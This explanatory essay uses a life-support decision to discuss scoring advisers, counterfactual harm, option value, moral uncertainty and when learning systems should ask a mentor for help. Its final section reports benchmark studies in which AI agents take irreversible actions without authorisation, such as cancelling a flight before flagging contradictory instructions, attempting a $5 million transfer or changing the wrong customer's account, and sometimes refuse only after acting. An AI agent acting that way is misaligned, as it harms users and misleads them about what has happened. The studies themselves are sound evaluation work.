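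If one person sees the other's choice before choosing, no scoring test works in general. A test can work, however, when one action has a known result, the other is risky, and the adviser speaks first. The coma decision qualifies if the AI makes its recommendation before the doctor decides, because everyone knows the result of withdrawing treatment. The test then measures how much worse the AI's recommendation was than the alternative if the doctor continues treatment, and records 0 if the doctor withdraws it.

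This test works, but it would be an appalling incentive. A doctor who wants to win would withdraw treatment when the AI is right to recommend it, because continuing would make the AI look good, and would continue treatment when the AI is wrong to recommend it, to expose the mistake. If the order is reversed, even the exception disappears. An adviser may know that the doctor was wrong to withdraw treatment, but can't prove it because nobody sees what treatment would have done.

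Some of these limits are less severe outside scoring tests. If the pair choose simultaneously, an outsider could test them only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in the other periods. The tests become so rare that the bad decisions they encourage hardly affect the long-run average, and the outsider still picks the right person with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

A more practical remedy is to ask both people to forecast the result of the action actually taken. The better-informed person will make smaller errors in the long run. A hospital could collect such forecasts from an AI adviser and its doctors for every patient whose treatment continues.

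All of these methods need a long series of decisions whose results people can observe soon afterwards. A self-spreading organism may be released only once, and a death after life support is withdrawn doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered. Accurate predictions about patients who stayed on treatment are some evidence of accuracy for those who were withdrawn from it, but the lack of overlap between the two groups again limits that evidence.

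### Counting what would have happened otherwise

So far, we have judged a decision only by its results. Some researchers think we should also consider what would have happened under the other option. A *counterfactual utility* scores a decision using both. It can express the medical principle "first, do no harm", for example by counting a death that a treatment causes as twice as bad as a death it fails to prevent.

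Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that this leads to absurd advice. Suppose you must play Russian roulette and may switch from a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. The outcomes are independent, so switching saves you with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills you with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If being saved counts for 0.5 and being killed for −1, switching is worth

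0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

and the rule tells you to keep the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil find the rule less absurd for a snakebite with two antidotes. One antidote fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the one-seventh who have a different condition. The probabilities are the same as with the guns, but switching antidotes now sacrifices particular people whom the first would have saved. To avoid bad advice about the guns, they propose comparing each option's chance of survival before applying the rule's extra weight for harm.

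In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that minimising harm can also give a doctor circular preferences. Their example has three options for tuberculosis and six possible outcomes, ranked from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
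| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. But no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. A doctor who keeps switching to the less harmful option therefore ends up with a worse option than the one they started with. If the ranks are used as values, all three options average 3.5, so comparing averages doesn't favor any of them.

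*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends counterfactual utility by proving that it satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice if we treat what would have happened as part of the outcome. A doctor who compares options two at a time can end up with circular preferences, because each comparison uses a different alternative. Judging every option against the full set always gives a consistent ranking.

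Koch and colleagues also apply the roulette numbers to a bail decision. In their example, cash bail raises the share of defendants who avoid rearrest from 83 to 86 percent, but causes some rearrests that release would have avoided. A judge who is reluctant to harm people through state coercion might reasonably prefer release. This example answers the charge of incoherence well. It also suggests that the weight on harm reflects a view about responsibility, which is out of place in roulette.

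A practical objection is that most counterfactual utilities require knowing how the same person would have done under both options, and records show only one. Koch and colleagues answer that some forms avoid this problem by adding up a separate value for each possible outcome. But they acknowledge that with only two options, these forms recommend the same policies as some ordinary utility.

The running case is unusual because we do know one of the two results: without treatment, the patient dies. Suppose that continuing treatment is the default and any harm from departing from it counts double. Withdrawal spares the patient the impaired state with probability 0.8 and denies them recovery with probability 0.2, so it is worth

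0.8 × 40 − 2 × 0.2 × 100 = −8

and treatment should continue. The ordinary calculation put withdrawal ahead by 12. If withdrawal is the default instead, continuing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 2 × 0.8 × 40 = −44, and treatment should stop. The choice now depends on which option counts as the default.

When continuing treatment is the default, doubling the harm has the same effect as valuing recovery at 200 instead of 100. But the patient valued recovery at 100, and the extra 100 comes from someone else's reluctance to cause a death. A doctor may have good reasons for that reluctance, but a system meant to apply the patient's values should not include it without telling the family.

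## Working out whether waiting is worth its cost

So far the doctors in the running case have had two options, withdrawing treatment now or continuing it. Hospitals often have a third, which is to treat for a limited time, watch for signs of recovery, and then decide. Whether this is better depends on how much harm the delay does and what the doctors can learn from it.

### Why an irreversible act must clear a higher bar

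Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop land that nobody could later restore. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) examined a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with the average benefit choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

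Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why with two periods. A planner who builds in the first period is stuck with the building in the second. A planner who preserves the land learns what each use is worth, then chooses again. Call the later value of the land *B*₀ if preserved and *B*₁ if developed. The gain from choosing after learning, instead of before, is

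E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This gain is never negative, because someone who can pick the better use in each situation does at least as well as someone who must pick one use for all of them. Arrow and Fisher called it *quasi-option value*.

In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* lists their three conditions: the investor can't fully recover the cost, the rewards are uncertain, and the investor can postpone the decision. Investing uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of investing.

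Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Investing today is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. An investor who waits a year learns which payoff is coming and invests only if it is 4. If next year's gains count for 0.9 of today's, waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.35

so the investor should wait, even though investing today would be profitable. Of the 1.35, the investor could get 0.9 by investing next year without having learned anything. The other 0.45 comes from learning and is the quasi-option value. Acting now is right only if it is worth more than both parts together. If next year's gains counted for only 0.6 of today's, waiting would be worth 0.9 and the investor should go ahead.

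Traeger shows that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is a different quantity from Arrow and Fisher's, although Fisher had argued that they were the same. In this example, Dixit and Pindyck's figure is 0.35, the amount by which waiting beats investing today. The two approaches recommend the same choice, but using a number from one in the other's rule can give the wrong answer.

These results apply to all-or-nothing choices. When a decision-maker can choose how much to build, and the benefits don't rise in proportion to the amount built, expecting to learn more isn't always a reason to hold back.

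### A trial period for the coma patient

Suppose a trial period of treatment places a burden on the patient and family, which we count as a loss of 5. Suppose also that a sign of recovery appears during this period in 80 percent of patients who would recover to an acceptable life and in 10 percent of the others. The table shows what would happen with 100 patients like this one.

| | Would recover | Would not recover | Chance of recovery | Value of continuing from here |
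|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 16 | 8 | 67 percent | +53.3 |
| No sign | 4 | 72 | 5 percent | −32.6 |

The doctors should therefore continue only if the sign appears, and the trial period is worth

0.2 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.1 × (−40) − 5 = 7.8

Withdrawing now is worth 0 and continuing without a trial period is worth −12, so the trial period is the best of the three. If the burden of the trial period exceeds 12.8, withdrawing now is better. The trial period also leads to some wrong decisions. Of the 100 patients, four who would have recovered die because the sign never appeared, and eight survive in the impaired state because the sign appeared even though they were not going to recover.

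A trial period also makes some earlier disagreements matter less. With only two options, the choice flipped when *w*, the value of the impaired state, crossed −25. The trial period is worth 11 + 0.08*w*, which makes it the best option for any *w* between −137.5 and −12.5. If *w* stays at −40, the trial period is best for any chance of recovery between about 11 and 55 percent. Specialists who estimate 20 and 35 percent disagreed when there were only two options, but both should now recommend a trial period.

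If the sign were equally common in both groups of patients, the doctors would learn nothing from the trial period, and it would be worth −5. It would also be worth −5 if the sign told them something but too little to change their decision. Suppose the sign appeared in 60 percent of patients who would recover and 40 percent of the others. Seeing it would raise the chance of recovery from 20 to 27 percent, but continuing treatment is the better choice only above 29 percent. The doctors would therefore withdraw treatment whether or not they saw the sign.

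The 80 percent figure is also harder to establish than it looks. If a hospital always withdraws treatment when the sign is absent, the sign will appear to detect every recovery, because the four patients who would have recovered without showing the sign will have died.

### What waiting can teach when no outcome arrives

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, explains in a chapter on quasi-option value that the usual rule for weighing costs and benefits changes only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The outcome of an unscored decision never provides that opportunity.

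The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. The sign of recovery, by contrast, appears only if treatment continues, and treatment also keeps the choice open. With a self-spreading organism, learning conflicts with keeping the choice open, because the most informative experiment would be to release it, and that would end the choice. A government that waits learns nothing about the organism unless somebody studies it in the meantime.

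For unscored decisions, the benefit of waiting has to come from studies, reflection or a better decision-maker. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* similarly argues that delay in general helps only if a later decision will be better informed or the action itself will become more beneficial.

A study could measure how often the sign appears in patients whose treatment continues regardless of what it shows. A better decision-maker might be a relative who has not yet arrived, or a person an AI system can ask for help. Suppose a predictor gives a 70 percent chance that the patient would refuse treatment. With the values used earlier for that case, continuing is worth +2.4. A relative is on the way with a letter that settles the patient's wishes. There is a 30 percent chance that it says to continue, which would make continuing worth 36. If it says to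 stop, stopping is worth 0. Leaving the trial period aside, waiting for the letter is worth 0.3 × 36 − 2.4 = 8.4 more than deciding now, minus whatever is lost by waiting.

Reflection is harder to value, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show how to do it. In their example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Malaria nets would add 100,000 years of healthy human life, while campaigns against cages would give 380 million hens one cage-free year each. She is 99 percent sure that a hen's cage-free year has no moral value, and sees a 1 percent chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The expected value of the campaigns is therefore 38,000 healthy human years, so she chooses the nets.

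If she learned that the hens do matter, the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million years and she would gain 3.7 million by switching to them. A 1 percent chance of that gain is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the price of the nets. Research into ethics is worth less if it sometimes reaches the wrong answer.

| How often the research reaches the right answer | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|
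| Always | $3.7 million |
| 90 percent of the time | $2.3 million |
| 75 percent | $0.3 million |
| 70 percent | Nothing |

At 70 percent the research would still change her beliefs, but never enough for her to move the grant. The weak sign of recovery failed for the same reason. The example is a good argument that a few weeks of thought can be worth a lot before a large irreversible decision. Its weak point is the left-hand column, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check the research against. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study changed your mind, but this shows only that study changes views, not that the new views are right.

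### When waiting closes the choice

The calculation assumed that the doctors could still withdraw treatment after the trial period. They may not be able to. A patient who begins to breathe unaided no longer depends on a ventilator, so switching it off would no longer end their life, even if they are left in the state they would have refused. Suppose this happens to a share *q* of the patients who show no sign of recovery. The trial period is then worth

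7.8 − 24.8*q*

and stops paying when *q* passes about 31 percent.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and warns that delay often gradually reduces an action's benefits and sometimes removes the chance to act at all. The Center for Growth and Opportunity observes that governments rarely repeal regulations. A ban on releasing an organism "until more is known" could easily stay in force after more is known, so the option-value argument can count against a precautionary rule as well as for one.

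This is a good objection to ignoring the downsides of delay, but a builder can answer it by including them in the calculation, as with *q*. The harder problem in practice is that a temporary delay may never end. When a trial period ends without the sign, the family may ask for another. With a 5 percent chance of recovery, a second trial period with an equally accurate and independent sign would be worth about −4.6. Before the first trial period begins, the doctors and the family should agree on how long it will last and what would count as the sign, since both will be harder to discuss afterwards.

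### Three rules for choosing

Besides expected value, we can use regret to choose between the three options. Regret here is how far an option falls short of the best one for that kind of patient. The next table separates patients who would recover from patients who would not. The trial period is worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 on average to the first group and 0.1 × (−40) − 5 = −9 to the second.

| Option | Would recover | Would not recover | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
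|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Continue | 100 | −40 | −12 | −40 | 40 |
| Trial period | 75 | −9 | 7.8 | −9 | 25 |

The trial period is the best option under *expected value* and under *minimax regret*, which means picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Withdrawal is the best option under *maximin*, which means picking the option with the least bad worst result.

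Using expected value assumes that the 0.2 is a meaningful probability and that a large enough gain for some patients can make up for losses to others. Maximin needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can defend any. But it would require withdrawing treatment from this patient even if the chance of recovery were 99 percent, because the worst result of continuing would still be −40. MacAskill and colleagues mention the possibility of using expected value when the probabilities are definite and maximin when we have no idea what they are.

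Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but it gives weight to missed recoveries. However, its answer can depend on which options we list and how we divide the patients. Suppose we add an experimental drug worth 150 to patients who would recover and −200 to the others. The rule rejects the drug, but adding it raises the trial period's largest regret to 75 and continuing's to only 50, so the rule now selects continuing. Even without the drug, the answer changes if we divide patients further by whether they would show the sign. A patient who would recover but shows no sign gets −5 from the trial period and could have had 100. This regret of 105 is the largest in the table, so the rule again selects continuing.

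Expected value doesn't change with either of these choices, and for the coma patient it requires only a rough probability, since any chance of recovery from 11 to 55 percent leads to the trial period. That makes it the best of the three rules for this patient. For the release of a self-spreading organism, specialists may be unable to defend even a range that wide. Expected value would then give an exact-looking answer based on an invented probability, while maximin would rule out the release if anyone could describe how it might leave the world worse off.

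### Acting on several moral views

All three rules measure a result by the patient's own values. A doctor may be unsure that this is the right measure, and may think there is some chance that it is wrong to stop treatment while recovery is possible, whatever the patient would have wanted.

One proposal is to treat this doubt like doubt about the facts. *Expected choiceworthiness* multiplies the strength of each view's reasons for an option by the doctor's confidence in that view, then adds up the results. Suppose the doctor gives the patient-centred view 80 percent and the life-preserving view 20 percent, and the second view scores continuing at 10, the trial period at 4 and withdrawal at 0. The trial period is then worth

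0.8 × 7.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.04

and continuing is worth 0.8 × (−12) + 0.2 × 10 = −7.6. But the second view's points have no agreed size. If we multiply them all by 20, the view still says exactly the same thing about the three options. The trial period is now worth 22.2 and continuing is worth 30.4, so a view that the doctor thinks is probably wrong decides the case.

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, killing a person scores −1,000 under ordinary morality and letting one die scores −1. Someone who sees no moral difference between the two could mean that letting die is as bad as killing, so both score −1,000, or that killing is no worse than letting die, so both score −1. Even a little confidence in the first version can dominate a decision about life support, while the second hardly affects it. When two views share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling their scores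 so that they vary equally. In the doctor's case this roughly doubles the life-preserving view's points, and the trial period scores highest. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show that the stakes for this patient are equally high under both views.

Another way to avoid the comparison is to rank the views. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning system in which the concerns of a higher-ranked moral theory always come first. The system needs another method for theories of equal rank. If the life-preserving view ranked highest, the doctor would continue treatment however bad the impaired state was.

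In 2009, Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral view sends delegates in proportion to our confidence in it, though he offered this as a metaphor that was not exactly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the false belief gives a majority a reason to bargain with small minorities.

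Suppose that 45 of 100 delegates want to withdraw treatment, 40 want to continue and 15 want a trial period. Each of the two large groups scores its favourite option at 10, the trial period at 7 and the option it opposes at 0. If everyone votes for their favourite, and each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the vote, the first group expects 0.45 × 10 + 0.15 × 7 = 5.55 and the second expects 5.05. Both prefer a certain 7, so they agree on the trial period without anyone comparing one group's points with the other's. A view also gets no extra delegates for treating the stakes as enormous, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness can let such a view decide the outcome.

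Bargaining is needed because the simpler approach of giving each view its share fails for life support. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) argues that donors torn between two charities should split their money, but a doctor must either withdraw a ventilator or leave it in place. Even when splitting is possible, it can be disastrous. In one of the paper's examples, ten giraffes and twenty canaries are trapped in separate mine shafts as the water rises. Blocking either shaft with bricks saves the animals in it, and blocking neither saves some of both. A literal split would divide the bricks between the shafts, and all the animals would die.

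The parliament has a serious flaw of its own, which Newberry and Ord acknowledge. Suppose three views each have a third of the delegates. The first prefers withdrawal, then the trial period, then continuing. The second prefers the trial period, then continuing, then withdrawal. The third prefers continuing, then withdrawal, then the trial period, which it rejects as a half-measure. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer withdrawal to the trial period, two-thirds prefer the trial period to continuing, and two-thirds prefer continuing to withdrawal. If the delegates vote on one pair at a time, whoever sets the order can decide the result.

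In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) model the problem as bargaining without voting. They leave open whether this is better than expected choiceworthiness. For a builder, the parliament may be most useful for searching for compromises, which are easy to miss if you consider only the option each view ranks highest.

### Caution and the default

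Any bargain depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree, and a party that prefers this fallback has less reason to compromise. The same problem affects AI systems designed to be cautious. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) propose a parliament of AI models with different outlooks that can act only if a large share of its members agree. They expect its mistakes to be mostly failures to act, which people can correct later. They say the idea depends on action being riskier than temporary inaction, and is much less appealing in combat or on a motorway.

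Whether a patient stays on life support can depend on which option counts as inaction. Suppose such a parliament has ten members, eight of whom favour withdrawal, and it needs nine votes to depart from the default. If continuing is the default, treatment continues against the judgement of eight members, but if withdrawal is the default, the same ten members end the patient's life. The family can't predict the outcome from knowing only that the system is cautious.

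Option value offers a partial answer, because it favours whatever keeps the choice open, and this isn't always the status quo. When an unconscious stranger arrives at an emergency department, doing nothing would settle the matter, while treatment leaves time to find out who the patient is and what they would want. A builder can therefore choose the default by asking which mistake people could still correct, and give it an end date so that it doesn't become permanent. (Postponing a choice for a whole society raises the further question of who may set that date.)

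This answer no longer applies once the trial period ends without a sign of recovery. Withdrawal is irreversible, and continuing may soon become irreversible too if the patient starts to breathe unaided. Neither option is still the cautious one, so the doctors and family have to decide based on a 5 percent chance of recovery and their best estimate of *w*.

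## Making an AI system stop and ask for help

A doctor whose patient shows no sign of recovery by the end of a trial period might ask a colleague or the patient's family what to do. Some researchers have worked out when a learning system should ask for help, and others have tested whether today's AI agents stop before doing something they can't undo.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives 1 point per step forever, and the other leads to a state that gives nothing forever. The learner has no information about which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Over 1,000 steps, a learner that guesses loses about 500 points on average, and it can't change its choice after seeing the result.

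*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two worlds that differ only in which action is the trap. Any learner without prior knowledge must do badly in at least one of them, so a better algorithm would not help. Kosoy adds that algorithms with standard guarantees for general environments eventually fall into every trap they meet, because they explore by trying random actions. Their guarantees rely on the measure of regret described earlier, which does not count a disaster once it has happened.

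### Learning with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the learner a mentor. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does that. The learner never finds out how good any action was, so this setting is unusually close to an unscored decision.

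Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the learner tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. An action that is 99.9 percent safe sounds acceptable, but the chance of getting through 1,000 of them is only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The goal is therefore for the learner's total risk, and not just its average risk per step, to approach the mentor's.

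To avoid asking every time, the learner has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using an answer from a different situation adds at most

*L* × (distance between the two situations)

to the risk, where *L* is a fixed number. Their example is a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If *L* were 0.05 per millimetre, treating the second like the first would add at most 0.005. The assumption fails if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, unless the learner's measure of distance places the two spots far apart.

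The learner then works as follows:

1. It keeps a record of unfamiliar situations in which it asked, with the mentor's answers. The record starts empty.
2. In each new situation, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
3. The learner finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that action.
4. If that situation is close enough, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does, and adds the answer to the record.
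5. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the proposals improve.

The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance rule limits how much risk each mistake adds.

This is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof uses a patchwork of situations. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range has 10,000 equal sections, each with its own right action out of two. An answer in one section gives no information about the next. Local generalisation keeps the cost of a wrong action small, averaging 1 in 40,000 if *L* is 1. But a learner that meets a million situations and asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, and it guesses wrong in about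 half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is

(1 − 1/40,000)⁴⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00001

The positive result rules out such patchworks by assuming that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn from examples in the ordinary setting, where catastrophes are impossible. Simplicity is defined here using two standard measures of complexity, the VC and Littlestone dimensions. Under this assumption, the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of situations in which it asks for help both shrink towards zero as the number of situations grows.

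In later work, Plaut and colleagues extended this to learners that must also earn rewards, in a world where each action affects what happens next. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place but chooses their own actions. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner ends up in Hell, the learner's regret grows at every step.

The share of steps in which the learner asks for help falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. The table ignores constant multipliers, so only the pattern in its values is meaningful.

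| Features | 1 step | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| 2 | 100 percent | 22 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 | 100 percent | 66 percent | 53 percent |

Patients have far more than ten relevant features, so this learner would keep asking for help for a very long time. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that starting with existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which would take a flawless novelty detector that nobody has built.

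### Other rules for asking

Kosoy's learner can outperform its advisor, because the advisor must never enter a trap but only has to take the best action some of the time. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, draws one according to its current beliefs, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If not, it lets the advisor act. The proof requires a finite number of states and hypotheses, but in a hospital no two patients are exactly the same.

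*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that chooses the plan with the best worst case among its most probable models of the world. It keeps models in order of probability until their total reaches, say, 95 percent. Suppose it keeps three models, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08. Plan A is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under the three, and plan B is worth 0.5 under all of them. An ordinary learner would choose A, which is worth about 0.8 on average. The pessimistic learner prefers B, because A might be worth only 0.1. It then samples a model of the world and a guess about how its mentor would act, and asks the mentor for help if the mentor would beat 0.5 in that world by more than a random margin.

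With enough pessimism, this learner will probably never cause an event in a chosen class unless the mentor has caused it before. The designers don't need to define the disaster they fear, which is very attractive for a decision like releasing a self-spreading organism. But the same caution would stop the learner from being the first to do something wonderful, and the method requires calculations that are intractable in general. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a learner with several mentors and bounds its regret relative to the best of them, but leaves a computable version to future work.

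Cohen and Hutter also warn against relying on a mentor who only watches and intervenes. A person may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never have taken those actions by accident themselves. It is therefore safer for an AI system to ask "What would you do?" than "May I do this?", but most AI products ask for permission.

### A mentor for one novel decision

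A system that faces a single novel decision has no similar case on record, so it should ask its mentor. It then does whatever the mentor does, so its regret compared with the mentor is exactly zero, even if the mentor chooses at random. This guarantee ensures a good decision only if the mentor makes one. The system also has no later decisions in which to use what it learned.

Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is no such mentor, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". Letting the learner do nothing when unsure only partly replaces a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that can abstain but has nobody to ask, and proves that if every case is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to explore.

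For the coma patient, the value of asking depends on what the mentor knows that the system doesn't. Take the earlier case in which the patient has a 70 percent chance of refusing treatment (continuing is then worth −12) and a 30 percent chance of accepting it (+36). Leaving the trial period aside, the system would continue, for an average of +2.4. If it instead asks a relative who judges the patient's wishes correctly with probability *a*, and follows the answer, the result is worth

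0.3 × *a* × 36 − 0.7 × (1 − *a*) × 12 = 19.2*a* − 8.4

| Accuracy of the relative | Value of following their answer | Gain over not asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| 68 percent (surrogates' average) | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 58 percent (surrogates, for dementia) | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 50 percent | 1.2 | −1.2 |

Below about 56 percent, the system should not simply follow the relative. A typical relative is useful, but much less so than one would expect of a "mentor".

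A doctor who learned from the same hospital records as the system may add nothing, because they would share its mistakes. There may be nobody with relevant experience to ask about the organism.

### Whether current agents stop

Mentor theory assumes that a system can tell when to ask for help. Researchers have begun to test this assumption in AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to book travel, move money or delete files.

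*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25 percent.

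Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling 59.5 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 59.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and an average of 45.7 percent. On average, models completed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have completed but held back on only 59.1 percent of the tasks they should not have completed. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the exact scores are already old. But success at completing tasks did not predict restraint, and in some model families newer versions completed more tasks while holding back less reliably.

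The agents were no more cautious when a task involved changing data. They refused or asked in 63 percent of those tasks and in 62 percent of tasks that involved only reporting data. When the reason to stop could be discovered partway through a task and the agent failed to stop, the warning had already appeared in a tool's output in 74 percent of cases.

The agent acted first and refused afterwards in 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those where it should have held back. In one task, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. Refusing after an irreversible act is worse than an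 ordinary mistake because it leads the user to think nothing has happened.

AI agents may fail to stop and ask for help partly because developers reward them for finishing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call this *compliance bias* in *Designing for Doubt*. They point out that in one widely used test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checks. Some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. Raters also tend to prefer confident answers, so training on human feedback can make agents less likely to ask for help.

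One proposal is to block an AI agent's next action whenever the agent lacks a necessary detail, cannot confirm an important fact or has no authority to make a major commitment. The agent must then ask for the detail, run one limited check or hand the task over. In 144 scenarios, this blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions, while 75 to 92 percent of authorised scenarios remained usable.

### What the agent can see

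Whether an agent stops also depends on what its tools show it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and a tool that carried them out irreversibly. Sometimes two reservations matched the name. The researchers varied what the search returned and recorded how often each agent acted without asking. They tested 36 earlier agents and the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026.

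| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 percent | 96 to 100 percent |
| One of two records, with no warning | 79 percent | 93 to 100 percent |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 percent | 3 to 14 percent |
| One of two, with a count showing two | 54 percent | 0 percent |
| Both records | 20 percent | 0 percent |

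Models have improved at this in a short time. The newest ones opened the second record whenever the search counted it, and then never cancelled either reservation. Most earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked, but many cancelled anyway. Adding a line to the instructions that limited them to what the user's words authorised reduced the cancellation rate from 54 to 9 percent, but it also made them hesitate when there was only one record.

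The second row matters more for novel decisions, because better models didn't help there. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the search results look the same whether one record exists or two, any agent will act before asking equally often in both cases. The same logic applies in Heaven or Hell. An unfamiliar danger may not produce a warning sign that the agent can respond to.

They also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a standard test of customer-service agents. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The fix was to make the search require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. Agents then completed nearly as many tasks as when there was only one such customer.

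Giving 13 of the earlier agents a tool for undoing the action made those that had held back more willing to act. With such a tool, an agent can act and then tell the user about the doubt while there is still time to object, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two did so in at most half of those runs.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

If agents don't reliably notice that an action is irreversible, a developer can label the actions in advance. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can then delete. *Compensable* actions allow only a partial remedy, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. *Irreversible* actions, such as deleting the only copy of some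 data, have no acceptable remedy. If an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, then by definition no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. Developers therefore gain more from redesigning tools or moving irreversible steps to the end than from making the agent cleverer.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels, from R0 for actions that only read to R4 for effects such as disclosing a secret. For exact restoration, they require that

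- somebody has a full record of the earlier state
- the person or system responsible can restore it without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change

A deleted public post fails the last condition because people may remember it. Even restoring a file from a backup can do harm by erasing a colleague's later work.

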